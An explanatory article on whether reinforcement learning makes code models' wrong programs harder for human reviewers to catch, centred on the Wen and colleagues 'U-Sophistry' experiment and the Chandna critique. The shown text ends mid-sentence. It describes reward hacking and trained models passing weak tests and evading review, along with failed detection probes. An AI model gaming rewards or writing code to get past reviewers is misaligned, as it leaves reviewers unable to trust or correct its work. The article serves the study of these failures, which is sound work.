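# Reduced readability of model-written code as a way past human review

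## How model-written code is rewarded and reviewed

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from a description in ordinary language. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of text and code. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of respondents reported using AI coding agents, which are code models that can also edit files and run commands. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, the figure was 59%, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

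A reviewer still has to judge whether the code is correct, and reviewers can approve programs that are wrong. Developers cannot pay experts to judge every training attempt, so they train models on cheaper scores that stand in for a reviewer's verdict. Some researchers suspect that this training unintentionally makes wrong programs harder to read and more likely to pass the few test cases a reviewer tries, so reviewers approve more of them.

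### The training loop

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out the standard recipe. For one programming problem the model writes a group of programs. The training system runs each of them on a set of unit tests, short checks that feed a program an input and compare its output with the expected answer. In the simplest scheme a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each score with the rest of the group:

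$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of program $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result $A_i$ is the program's advantage. The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely.

If the model writes eight programs and three pass, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

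Every part of a program gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped earn the score, so the update also favours whatever else the passing programs have in common, such as their layout or variable names. For example, if two of the three passing programs use tangled nested loops but only one of the five failing programs does, the advantages add up to about +1.8 for the tangled style and −1.8 for the tidy style. The model then moves towards tangled loops on this problem, even if the loops had nothing to do with passing. Over thousands of problems, accidental associations tend to cancel out and consistent ones remain.

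Some tests used to score model-written code depend on arbitrary details. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe tests that call a private piece of code the task description never mentions. A correct solution without that code scores 0, so training favours solutions that happen to match the unstated detail.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and sorts the scores used to train code models into three families: checks by tools, such as tests; resemblance to a reference solution; and learned evaluators, which are models trained to predict a judgement. Tests dominate, but the use of scores based on preferences is growing fastest. The best-known learned evaluator is the one used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of outputs, and developers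 train a second model to imitate those judgements. They then train the code model to get higher scores from the second model.

Ordinary use of a coding assistant can also supply judgements. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team mined the replies that senior engineers gave to a coding assistant during their daily work. If an engineer accepted a result and went straight on to the next request, the team counted this as implicit approval, but an engineer who had overlooked a bug would have replied in the same way.

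### Three scores for one program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of such training with real reviewers. It distinguishes three quantities that people usually treat as one when they talk about "good code".

The *oracle reward* measures what the developers want. For a program, this is usually whether it passes the full set of tests, written by people without a time limit. The *training reward* is the score that training increases. It is easier to obtain but only approximates a reviewer's judgement. *Human approval* is how often reviewers call a program correct, whether or not it is.

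A short program can make all three disagree. The task is to find the length of the longest run of identical letters in a string. For example, "aabbbc" gives 3.

```python
def longest_run(text):
    best = 0
    count = 0
    previous = None
    for letter in text:
        if letter == previous:
            count = count + 1
        else:
            best = max(best, count)
            count = 1
            previous = letter
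    return best
```

The program walks along the string, counts repeats, and saves the count whenever the letter changes. Suppose the training reward is based on two simple tests, "aaab" and "aabbc". The program correctly returns 3 and 2, so its training reward is 1. The full set of tests also contains "abbb", for which the program returns 1 instead of 3 because the string ends before another change of letter makes it save the final count. Its oracle reward is therefore 0. A reviewer who tries something like "aaab" sees the right answer and approves the program, while one who tries "aaaa" gets 0 and rejects it. If six reviewers in ten approve, human approval is 60%.

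The opposite disagreement also happens. A correct program that nobody can follow has an oracle reward of 1, but cautious reviewers may still give it little approval.

*Reward hacking* means raising the training reward without doing better at the intended task. The Qwen Team uses the term more narrowly, for an agent exploiting a leak, such as by fetching the official fix from the internet, and treats wrong programs that pass weak tests as a separate kind of error. Wen and colleagues use the wider sense, which covers both. More importantly for review, they distinguish hacking that raises only the automatic score from hacking that also raises human approval. Much reward hacking is of the first kind. For example, a model trained on a crude measure of summary quality can end up writing barely readable summaries that anyone who looks at them will reject. Raising human approval as well is harder,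 since the model never observes the reviewers who will later read its code. It is possible because the training reward comes from human judgement, or imitates it, and so shares some of its blind spots.

### Reading and running

Reviewers can check a program in two main ways, by reading it or by running it on inputs whose answers they know. *Grounded Copilot*, a study by Barke and colleagues, lists both among programmers' strategies, along with using automatic analysis tools, consulting documentation, and judging by familiar patterns. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) treats that study as its closest forerunner.

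*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that 52.8% of scientists' accounts of how they checked code mentioned running it, 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a proper suite of tests. Running the code included just starting the program and seeing no error, a check that `longest_run` passes on every string. Professional software teams may well be stricter than scientists who program.

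Running a program shows for certain only how it handles the inputs tried. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, too many to test them all. `longest_run` fails only when the last run is longer than every run before it, which happens in about 3 in 100 random strings of this kind. A reviewer who tried three random strings would miss the fault roughly nine times in ten. Reviewers who think about awkward cases do much better than chance, but it takes time to think of those cases and work out the right answer for each.

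Long, carefully collected test sets also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues audited 1,854 distinct model-written fixes that had passed their tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. About 26% were wrong by a strict rule that required two AI models to label the fix incorrect and a script to show it breaking something that used to work. One such fix, to the data-analysis library pandas, passed every original test while ignoring an option that users can set. The 26% figure may be too high, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the fixes judged wrong by hand, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other 12. It may also be too low, because the rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete. An oracle reward built from tests is therefore also an approximation, though a much closer one than a reward built from two simple cases.

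Reading a program can in principle cover every input, because the text determines what the program does on all of them. In practice, the reader has to track the values of several variables through each branch and loop, and each new branch adds to the paths that execution can take. Rice's theorem (1953) also rules out any general procedure for deciding nontrivial questions about behaviour for every possible program. So readers take shortcuts, looking for familiar patterns and for the places where mistakes usually occur. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes, and in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

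The two means also depend on each other. A reviewer who reads `longest_run` closely will notice that `best` changes only in the `else` branch, wonder what happens when the string ends first, and test the function with "abbb". A reviewer who cannot follow the code has to guess at inputs, and most people guess simple ones.

Developers also use language models to review code at scale. These model reviewers, too, judge code by reading and testing it, and they have similar weaknesses. The Qwen Team found that its model reviewers often read the code without running anything, or wrote too few tests that were too simple to expose real bugs, and passed wrong code that looked plausible.

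### Readability, legibility and checkability

*Readability* is how easily a person can follow what a piece of code does. Software engineers have no single measure of it. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) distinguishes readability from understandability because developers may judge code readable and still have trouble understanding it. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics* (2023) describes earlier research in which none of the automatic metrics investigated accurately captured understandability. A count of loops or branches is only a clue to how hard the code is for a person to understand.

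*Legibility* is how reliably a person with limited time can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by inspecting them. This sense, the one that matters for review, comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a smaller model could check. Their results concern grade-school mathematics, and code appears only as an illustration. The word can mislead because Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reserve it for the visual side of code, such as spacing and indentation.

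Legibility in this sense is a property of a whole set of outputs, including both correct and incorrect programs. A reviewer who approves every program will be right about all the correct ones but will miss every incorrect one.

*Checkability* is the formal counterpart, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two conditions. The prover model, $\pi$, writes solutions, and the verifier model, $v$, outputs 1 to accept a solution or 0 to reject it. The function $c(x, z)$ is 1 if $z$ is a correct solution to problem $x$, and 0 otherwise.

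$$\text{Completeness: for every } x,\quad c(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness: for every } \pi' \text{ and } x,\quad c(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

Completeness requires the prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept each solution. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover $\pi'$ in the same family of models, including one trained to fool it. Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so researchers look for a verifier that usually accepts correct work and is rarely fooled into accepting wrong work. A verifier that tested `longest_run` only on "aaab" and "aabbc" would wrongly accept it, and that single error violates soundness.

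Checkability depends on the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture everything people want from legibility. For example, a small model might be able to check a solution that would confuse a person.

Ordinary code can have one of these properties without the other. `longest_run` is tidy, with sensible names and a single loop, but its fault is easy to miss because a line is missing and every line that is there looks right. Other programs are hard to read but easy to test. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate illegible code with a bitonic sorter, a fast sorting routine whose text gives most readers little idea of why it works. It compares and swaps items at positions fixed in advance. By a theorem called the zero-one principle, any sorter of that kind that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length will correctly sort every list of that length.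 A reviewer could run all 256 such lists of eight items in a moment and know that the routine works for eight items, without understanding the code.

### What it means for code to evade review

Code "evades" review when wrong programs get past reviewers more often than before. The term doesn't imply that the model planned this, and the training loop can produce the effect without a plan.

If one of the three passing programs in the earlier group of eight is wrong in a way the tests missed, its advantage is still +1.29, the same as that of the two correct ones. A wrong program that fails the tests gets −0.77. Each update therefore makes mistakes that the tests catch less common and mistakes that they miss more common. It also reinforces any habit of style that regularly accompanies the missed mistakes. If reviewers have the same blind spots as the training reward, they will miss those mistakes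 too. Wen and colleagues call the outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended" by the developers. The process does not require the model to have any concept of a reviewer.

How strongly an update reinforces incorrect programs that pass the tests depends on what else it rewards. Correct programs in the same group also move the model towards correctness. If the model can write correct solutions, they may displace the incorrect ones that pass. On problems too hard for the model, incorrect programs that pass may be the only ones with a positive advantage.

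The usual measure of evasion is the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that reviewers call correct. It can rise because the model makes fewer of the mistakes reviewers catch or because it makes more of the mistakes they miss. For example, if a model writes 100 programs, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers miss 10 of those 50, the false positive rate is 20%. If training then removes half of the 40 mistakes reviewers catch and changes nothing else, 30 programs are wrong and reviewers still miss 10. The rate rises to 33%, although the model has improved and its users receive no more bad code than before. If training instead leaves 50 programs wrong but turns 10 of the mistakes reviewers catch into ones they miss, the rate rises to 40% and twice as many wrong programs get through. A false positive rate therefore means little without the number of correct programs.

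## The 2024 experiment on reviewers and trained code models

The most direct evidence that training can help incorrect code pass human review comes from the programming half of a study by Wen and colleagues, presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They trained a code model on a simple approximation of a reviewer's verdict, then asked ten programmers to judge programs the model wrote before and after the training. The reviewers approved many more of the programs written after training, although hardly more of those programs were correct. A parallel experiment on questions about long texts used a different model and different reviewers.

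### The model and its training reward

The code model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles like those in programming competitions. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and, on average, 34 unit tests. A program had to pass all of its problem's tests to earn the oracle reward.

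Wen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. The resulting model, called the starting model here, is the baseline for the comparison. It solved about 35% of the APPS test problems when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-tested it for *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a critique of the study's set-up.

Reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems then produced the trained model. The algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO. Like GRPO, PPO makes a program more likely if it scores better than expected. But PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score, while GRPO uses the average score of a group. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model.

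Ordinary RLHF would have needed a large set of human judgments of programs, and Wen and colleagues had none big enough, so they based the training reward on how reviewers test code. In a pilot study, their reviewers often judged programs by running simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. In training, a program therefore scores 1 if it passes the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 if it fails either, much like the training reward in the `longest_run` example.

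The "simplest" tests are the ones passed by the most programs sampled from the starting model, so they are also the worst at catching wrong programs. Suppose the starting model writes 100 programs for a problem and 35 are correct. If 90 programs pass one test and 50 pass another, including all 35 correct ones each time, the first test is simpler, but it lets through 55 wrong programs while the second lets through 15.

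The researchers later compared this reward with the reviewers' verdicts using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The training reward correlated with the verdicts at 0.59. Different reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so the reward predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did. The oracle reward correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, which means the verdicts tracked the two easiest tests more closely than the code's actual correctness.

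However, the square of the 0.59 correlation is about 0.35, so roughly two thirds of the variation in verdicts had other sources, including disagreement between reviewers.

### The reviewers and their task

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, and had each judge ten practice programs. They dropped people who cheated, for example by submitting explanations that looked like ChatGPT's, and people who were careless, for example by giving a program input in the wrong format and then calling the program incorrect. The ten who remained all had experience with Python, the language of the programs, and some had done competitive programming.

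Reviewers had ten minutes to review each program. They saw the problem description and the code, and they could run the code on any input. The interface blocked copying to stop reviewers from pasting the code into a chatbot. Reviewers did not know which model had written a program, and no reviewer saw the same problem twice.

A reviewer could call a program correct or wrong, with 100% or 75% confidence, or choose "unsure". The researchers counted only the two "correct" labels as approval. Reviewers earned $9 for a right verdict at 100% confidence, $4 for a right verdict at 75%, $2 for "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict at 100%.

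Under this scheme, claiming certainty always gives the highest expected pay. If a reviewer's verdict has probability $p$ of being right, the expected pay is $1 + 8p$ dollars at full confidence and $2 + 2p$ dollars at 75% confidence. Even a reviewer who is guessing, with $p = 0.5$, can expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the labels as probabilities.

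The payments don't favour approval over rejection, so they can't explain a rise in approvals. Reviewers are paid no less for missing a bug than for raising a false alarm. At work, a missed bug often does more harm than a false alarm, so reviewers there may approve less readily.

### Choosing and weighting the problems

The comparison uses 250 problems, each with one program from the starting model and one from the trained model. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of them from problems that both models had solved or both had failed, balancing the two groups. The other 50 came from problems that only one model had solved.

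This mixture differs from APPS as a whole, so the researchers weighted each verdict to correct for the difference when calculating approval, correctness and error rates. For example, if both models fail 60% of all problems but those problems make up only 40% of the sample, each verdict on them should count 1.5 times.

The experiment measured the false positive rate only on problems that both models got wrong. Any problem that the trained model solves drops out of the comparison, so the rate can't rise just because training fixed mistakes that reviewers would have caught anyway.

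Training can still raise the rate by replacing a hopeless program with one that fails only in rare cases. Reviewers will approve the new program more often, but the problem still counts as one that both models failed.

### Approval went up and accuracy went down

After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The reviewers' error rate across all verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%; random guessing would give 50%. Their false positive rate, the share of incorrect programs they approved, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

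The figures for approval and error together show which kind of mistake grew. Let $a$ be the share of programs that reviewers approve, $e$ their error rate and $c$ the share of programs that are correct. Let $w$ be the share that are wrong but approved, and $m$ the share that are correct but rejected. Then

$$a = c - m + w, \qquad e = w + m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{a + e - c}{2}$$

Approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, $w$, the share of programs that were both wrong and approved, rose by about 14.4 points and $m$ hardly changed, so nearly all the extra error came from wrong programs that were approved. If correctness rose by two points, the increase in $w$ would still be about 13 points.

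Most of the additional mistaken approvals came with the 75% label, even though the pay favoured 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reviewers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

Reviewers put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the starting model's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from one another. This rules out laziness as an explanation. But the times can't show how much harder the trained model's programs were to judge, because reviewers were already using nine of their ten minutes on the starting model's programs, which left little room for the average to rise.

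### How much ten reviewers can show

Nine of the ten reviewers had a higher error rate on the trained model's programs. If training made no difference and each reviewer's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would rise in about one in 93 experiments. Wen and colleagues wanted to check whether one or two unusually gullible reviewers accounted for the result, and the consistency across reviewers makes that unlikely.

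The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers ran a paired t-test on each reviewer's change in error rate and got p = 0.049, just under the customary limit of 0.05. If training had no real effect, an average change at least this far from zero would appear about one time in twenty. With ten reviewers, a two-sided p-value of that size means that the average rise was about 2.3 times its standard error. If the average was close to the 14.4 points reported overall, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 29 points, so the true effect could be negligible or twice as large as reported.

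Part of the uncertainty comes from how few programs each reviewer judged. If each program went to only one reviewer, each person saw about 25 from each model, so a single verdict changed that person's error rate by four points. The false positive rate is based on even fewer verdicts, since there were only about 100 problems that both models failed. Even if all those verdicts were independent, the rise of 18.3 points would have a standard error of about 7 points.

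Hiring more reviewers would shrink these margins, but all the later programs would still come from one trained model. Reinforcement learning depends on random choices, so a second run might have produced a model that wrote code differently. The t-test estimates how much the result might change with other reviewers, not with other models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this training run made this model's programs harder for such reviewers to judge, but weak evidence about how large the effect usually is.

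### Two wrong programs for one problem

One of the published examples concerns a list in which every number is 1 or −1. A query names two positions in the list. The program must print 1 if rearranging the whole list could make the numbers from the first position to the second add up to 0, and print 0 otherwise. The answer is 1 when that stretch has an even length and the list contains enough of each number to fill half the stretch.

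The starting model's program sorts the list and passes each query to a helper function, a named, separate piece of code that does one part of a task. Without two conditions that can never hold, and with longer variable names, the function amounts to this:

```python
def check(left, right):
    if numbers[left - 1] + numbers[right - 1] == 0:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The function tests only the two ends of the stretch, not its length, so it accepts stretches of three or five numbers, which can never add up to 0. Anyone who understands the problem can see this error in the few lines of `check`, and the reviewers found it easily.

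The trained model's program has no helper function. It sorts the queries by their second position, leaves the list in its original order, and handles everything inside nested loops. Its core, again with clearer names and without a counter that it updates but never uses, works like this:

```python
for i in range(n):
    total = total + numbers[i]
    while queries and queries[0][1] <= i:
        left, right, place = queries.pop(0)
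        if total - numbers[left - 1] == 0:
            answers.append(1)
        else:
            answers.append(0)
while queries:
    queries.pop(0)
    answers.append(0)
```

The code keeps a running total and, for each query, subtracts one number from it. That calculation has little to do with the problem, because it doesn't account for rearranging the list. The last three lines give 0 for every query that reaches the end of the list, whatever the list contains. The program also prints its answers in the sorted order of the queries, not the order they arrived in.

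Both programs are wrong. The trained model's program passes only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, yet it got past review. The reviewers couldn't easily follow it, so they put their effort into writing tests, and it passed all the tests they wrote.

Two very short lists show how this can happen.

| List | Positions in the query | Right answer | Starting model's program | Trained model's program |
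|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reviewer who tries the list of three numbers gets two right answers from the trained model's program and a wrong answer from the starting model's program. The list of two numbers gives the opposite impression. So a small input was enough to expose the fault, and a reviewer who understood the last three lines would know to try a query that reaches the end of the list.

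### How the wrong programs changed

Wen and colleagues compared the wrong programs from the two models and read the reviewers' explanations of their verdicts. They describe three changes.

The trained model's wrong programs were less readable by two measures. They had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. For code that isn't split into functions, this equals the number of branches and loops plus one. In the example with the list of 1s and −1s, the starting model's full program has one helper function and four branches and loops, while the trained model's program has no helper functions and seven branches and loops.

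The gap is larger in another example, where the problem asks whether two parallel lines can cover a given row of points. The starting model's program has five branches and a clear structure, and reviewers noticed a missing condition without running it. The trained model's program has eleven branches and loops. Its first check returns "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, which is right unless the three lie on a straight line. Reviewers gave up on following the logic and wrote three tests, and the program passed all three. It passed only 32.6% of the full tests, while the starting model's program, which reviewers had rejected, passed 58.1%.

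These percentages can overstate how close a program is to a solution. When the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", a program that always prints the same word can pass about half the tests. The starting model's program for this problem sorts the points by height, which loses their order along the row, so its 58.1% doesn't mean it was more than halfway to a solution.

The second change is that wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the tests a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. In one problem, the program must find the length of the longest word outside parentheses and the number of words inside them. The trained model's program passed four of a reviewer's tests and left the reviewer certain that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full tests. One of its faults is the same as in `longest_run`: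 it saves a word's length only when it reaches an underscore, so it misses a long word at the end of the text.

An incorrect program can pass reviewers' tests even when it is easy to read. In a problem about changing a car's tyres over a winter, the trained model's program counts the freezing days, divides by the number of days that winter tyres last, and rounds up. It is easy to follow and has three branches and loops, as many as the starting model's program. The formula is wrong because it ignores when the cold days fall, but the program still passed three of a reviewer's tests, including one that the starting model's program had failed.

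Wen and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to predict the tests people write and exploit them. A simpler explanation also fits. Training rewarded programs that worked on simple inputs, and the reviewers tried simple inputs, so a program that handles simple inputs in general will pass both sets of tests. The reviewers' tests were new to the model, so it hadn't just memorised answers.

The third change was that the model made fewer edge-case mistakes after training. Edge cases are unusual inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, and reviewers often scanned a program for code that might break on them before trying to understand it. A typical mistake is asking for an item beyond the end of a list, which makes a Python program crash.

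In a problem about a bone hidden under one of several shuffled cups, reviewers quickly found a slip of this kind in the starting model's program. The trained model's program had no such slip, and it passed both tests that the reviewers wrote. It tracks the bone and checks after each swap whether the bone has fallen into a hole, but it never checks for a hole under the bone's starting position. The program is nearly correct, and much closer to a solution than the starting model's, so some of the rise in the false positive rate reflects programs that had improved.

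The shortcut also works when a reviewer misjudges the slip. One problem describes a cinema queue where tickets cost 25 rubles and the clerk starts with no change. The starting model's program looks one and two places back in the queue without checking that anyone is there. Python treats position −1 as the last item in a list, so the program runs and takes the first customer's change from the last person in the queue, rather than causing the out-of-bounds error that Wen and colleagues predict. The program is still wrong, so reviewers who distrusted that line reached the right verdict.

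The trained model's program for the cinema problem checks that an earlier customer exists before looking two places back, so it lacks that clue. It passed five of the reviewers' tests. But if the first customer pays with a 25-ruble note and the second with a 100-ruble note, it wrongly reports that the clerk can give change, when the clerk owes 75 rubles and has only 25. A test with two customers would have exposed this error too.

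The changes reinforce each other. A reviewer who finds no obvious slip has to work out the logic, and if the code is too tangled for that in ten minutes, the reviewer can rely only on tests. Those tests are simple, and the training rewarded programs that pass simple tests. Wen and colleagues give no figures for how often the trained model's wrong programs passed all of a reviewer's tests or how much rarer the edge-case slips became, and they chose the examples to illustrate the patterns. The published programs therefore show how a reviewer can go wrong, but not how many mistaken approvals happened in each way.

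### Training on the full tests instead

If the original training reward caused the extra mistaken approvals, an accurate reward should prevent most of them. Wen and colleagues tested this by repeating the reinforcement learning with the oracle reward, which gave a program a score of 1 only if it passed every APPS test for its problem. Reviewers then judged programs for 160 of the 250 problems.

This time correctness improved. Any increase in approval and in the false positive rate was much smaller than under the earlier reward. The reviewers also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

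The same training procedure improved correctness in the control, where the reward was accurate, so a fault in the procedure is an unlikely explanation for the main result. The control is also evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on code always produces programs that fool reviewers. The two runs differed in how many tests a program had to pass, which suggests that the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward caused the main result. But the control was also a single run, and it used fewer problems. Wen and colleagues report neither helper functions nor complexity for the model it produced, so it is unclear whether the less accurate reward also made the code less readable.

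The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to plant flaws, but it did no better than chance on the model in this experiment.

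## Why the trained programs became harder to read

In the 2024 experiment, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity after training than before. The model may have learned to confuse its reviewers, but other causes could produce the same result.

One explanation is *selection*, in which reviewers approve wrong programs more often when they are tangled, so training reinforces the tangle. A developer would respond by making reviewers harder to fool. Another is *neglect*, in which readability has no effect on the reward and drifts while training changes other things. The developer would then reward readability. The last is a *competing pressure*, in which another part of the training, such as a length limit or a reward for speed, incidentally favours code that people struggle to follow. In that case, the developer would remove the pressure.

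### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model can write its programs in either a tidy or a tangled style, and let $G$ be the difference between the average training rewards of the two:

$$G = \bar r_{\text{tangled}} - \bar r_{\text{tidy}}$$

Training tends to make tangled code more common when $G$ is positive and less common when it is negative. When $G$ is zero, training has no consistent effect on style.

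Selection needs a score that comes from someone who reads the code, or from a model that imitates such a reader. Tangling helps a wrong program, because its fault becomes harder to see. It hurts a correct program, because cautious readers reject what they can't follow. Let $c$ be the share of programs that are correct, $g$ the approval that wrong programs gain from tangling, and $l$ the approval that correct programs lose. If $c$ is the same for both styles, then

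$$G = (1 - c)\,g - c\,l$$

If $g$ and $l$ are both 20 percentage points, $G$ is +6 points for a model that solves 35% of its problems and −6 points for a model that solves 65%. So selection should favour tangled code mainly on problems that the model usually gets wrong, and it can favour tidy code on other problems.

Under neglect, $G$ is zero. Style still changes, because single updates pick up chance associations and because a change in what a model writes often changes how it writes. The starting model got its style by imitating human solutions, and nothing in the later reward preserved that style. If neglect is the cause, correct programs should change as well as wrong ones, even with an accurate reward. The direction of the change isn't clear. Repeated runs might drift in different directions, unless drift usually makes programs muddled because there are more ways to write a muddled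 program than a clear one. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions to school mathematics problems became less legible under training for correctness alone. This fits neglect, but their finding didn't involve code.

A competing pressure makes $G$ positive for reasons unrelated to any reader. Suppose a length limit cuts off 10% of tidy programs and 2% of tangled ones, and 60% of the remaining programs in each style pass. The average reward is then 0.54 for tidy programs and 0.588 for tangled ones. This gap of about five points favours tangled code throughout training, so repeated runs should all move towards it. Correct programs should become more tangled too, and the effect should disappear when developers lift the limit.

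### What two tests can reward

The 2024 training reward depended only on a program's outputs in two simple tests. Rewriting a program to use nested loops and no helper functions would not have changed its score, as long as it gave the same outputs and fitted the length limit. In the notation above, $g$ and $l$ were both zero, so training could not have rewarded the model for confusing a reader.

This holds even if the model had learned some idea of a human reviewer from its earlier training and wrote tangled code to mislead one. The tangled code would have earned no extra reward, so training would not have favored it.

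The tests could still have favoured tangled code indirectly, if tangled programs passed more often. This could plausibly happen because a program can pass two easy tests by handling easy cases one at a time, each in its own branch, without solving the problem in general. For example, the trained model's program for the parallel-lines problem began by returning "Yes" for any three points. Every such shortcut raises cyclomatic complexity. These shortcuts should help less when a program must pass all of a problem's tests, so the model trained on the oracle reward should have written tidier code, but the study gives no readability figures for it.

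The two measures of readability could also partly reflect a single change, the merging of helper functions into the main program. If a main program with three branches calls a helper function with two, the two pieces have complexities of 4 and 3 when counted separately. Merging them gives one piece with a complexity of 6, although the number of branches is the same. Merging can't be the full explanation, because in the two published examples of tangled code the trained model's programs had more branches and loops in total.

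A program that handles simple inputs and doesn't crash earns a higher reward. This fairly directly explains the other changes that Wen and colleagues describe, the success on reviewers' tests and the rarer edge-case slips, but the reward doesn't explain the loss of readability as directly. The evidence supports the claim that the programs became harder to read and that some reviewers fell back on testing as a result, but not the claim that the model learned to evade reading.

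Ordinary RLHF could be different because its learned evaluator usually takes the program's text as input and imitates people who have read it, so it can acquire their weaknesses as readers. Training might then select for programs that exploit those weaknesses. The 2024 experiment did not test this because it used no such evaluator for code.

### The limits on programs and problem statements

A length limit may have been a competing pressure in the 2024 training run. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's released code and found that it limited both the problem statement and the model's program to 384 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol, and 384 tokens make perhaps 40 lines of Python.

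If a program exceeded the length limit, the grader received only the part that fitted. A truncated program usually crashes or prints nothing, so it scores 0. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write denser code to avoid this, and that reviewers then found the dense code harder to understand.

To see how many problem statements were too long, Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each one, cut the text to 384 tokens and looked for the marker. It was missing in roughly 30% of cases, though their summary gives about 35%. APPS statements usually end with the input format, the output format and worked examples, so a cut can remove what a program needs to read its input properly. In the forum version of the critique (2025), they suggest that the model might respond by writing more complex programs to cover cases that the missing text could have mentioned.

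These two limits would affect style differently. A limit on output discourages helper functions that a program uses only once, because defining and calling them takes extra tokens. But it doesn't explain why complexity went up, since branches take tokens too. Missing text could explain the extra branches, but it gives no obvious reason to drop helper functions. So the critique can explain both measures only by combining the two limits.

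The output limit may also have affected the baseline. Chandna and colleagues compared APPS's sample solutions with the limit because the starting model learned by imitating such solutions. The model may have learned to write incomplete programs if the researchers shortened the long solutions, or programs that the limit would later cut off if they left them whole. The released code doesn't show which happened because it omits this stage of training. In either case, the two models could differ partly because the trained model adapted to a limit that the starting model had never faced.

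Cut-off task statements could also have led to more mistaken approvals even if readability had not changed. A model that is given only part of a task will rarely solve it, so training may reinforce only wrong programs that happen to pass two easy tests.

The oracle-reward control suggests that the limits were not enough to cause the mistaken approvals. If the control used the same limits, it put similar pressure on the model to write short programs, yet mistaken approvals rose much less. The limits might still have caused the change in style. In the forum version, Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues explained most of the effect in programming, and they call for more analysis.

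Some of that analysis would need no new training. A researcher with the programs from both models could compare problems whose statements fit within the input limit with those that did not. If complexity rose equally in both groups, missing text was probably not the cause. The researcher could also count how many of the starting model's programs exceed 384 tokens. If hardly any do, the output limit had little effect on style.

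### The failed replication

The critique's title refers to the whole study, but the failed replication covered only the question-answering half, which involved no code. In that half, a model reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. A learned evaluator, called a reward model, then scores the response.

Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original set-up and, as before, the reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy slipped. But the trained models had learned to give the same letter almost every time, whatever the question. The starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

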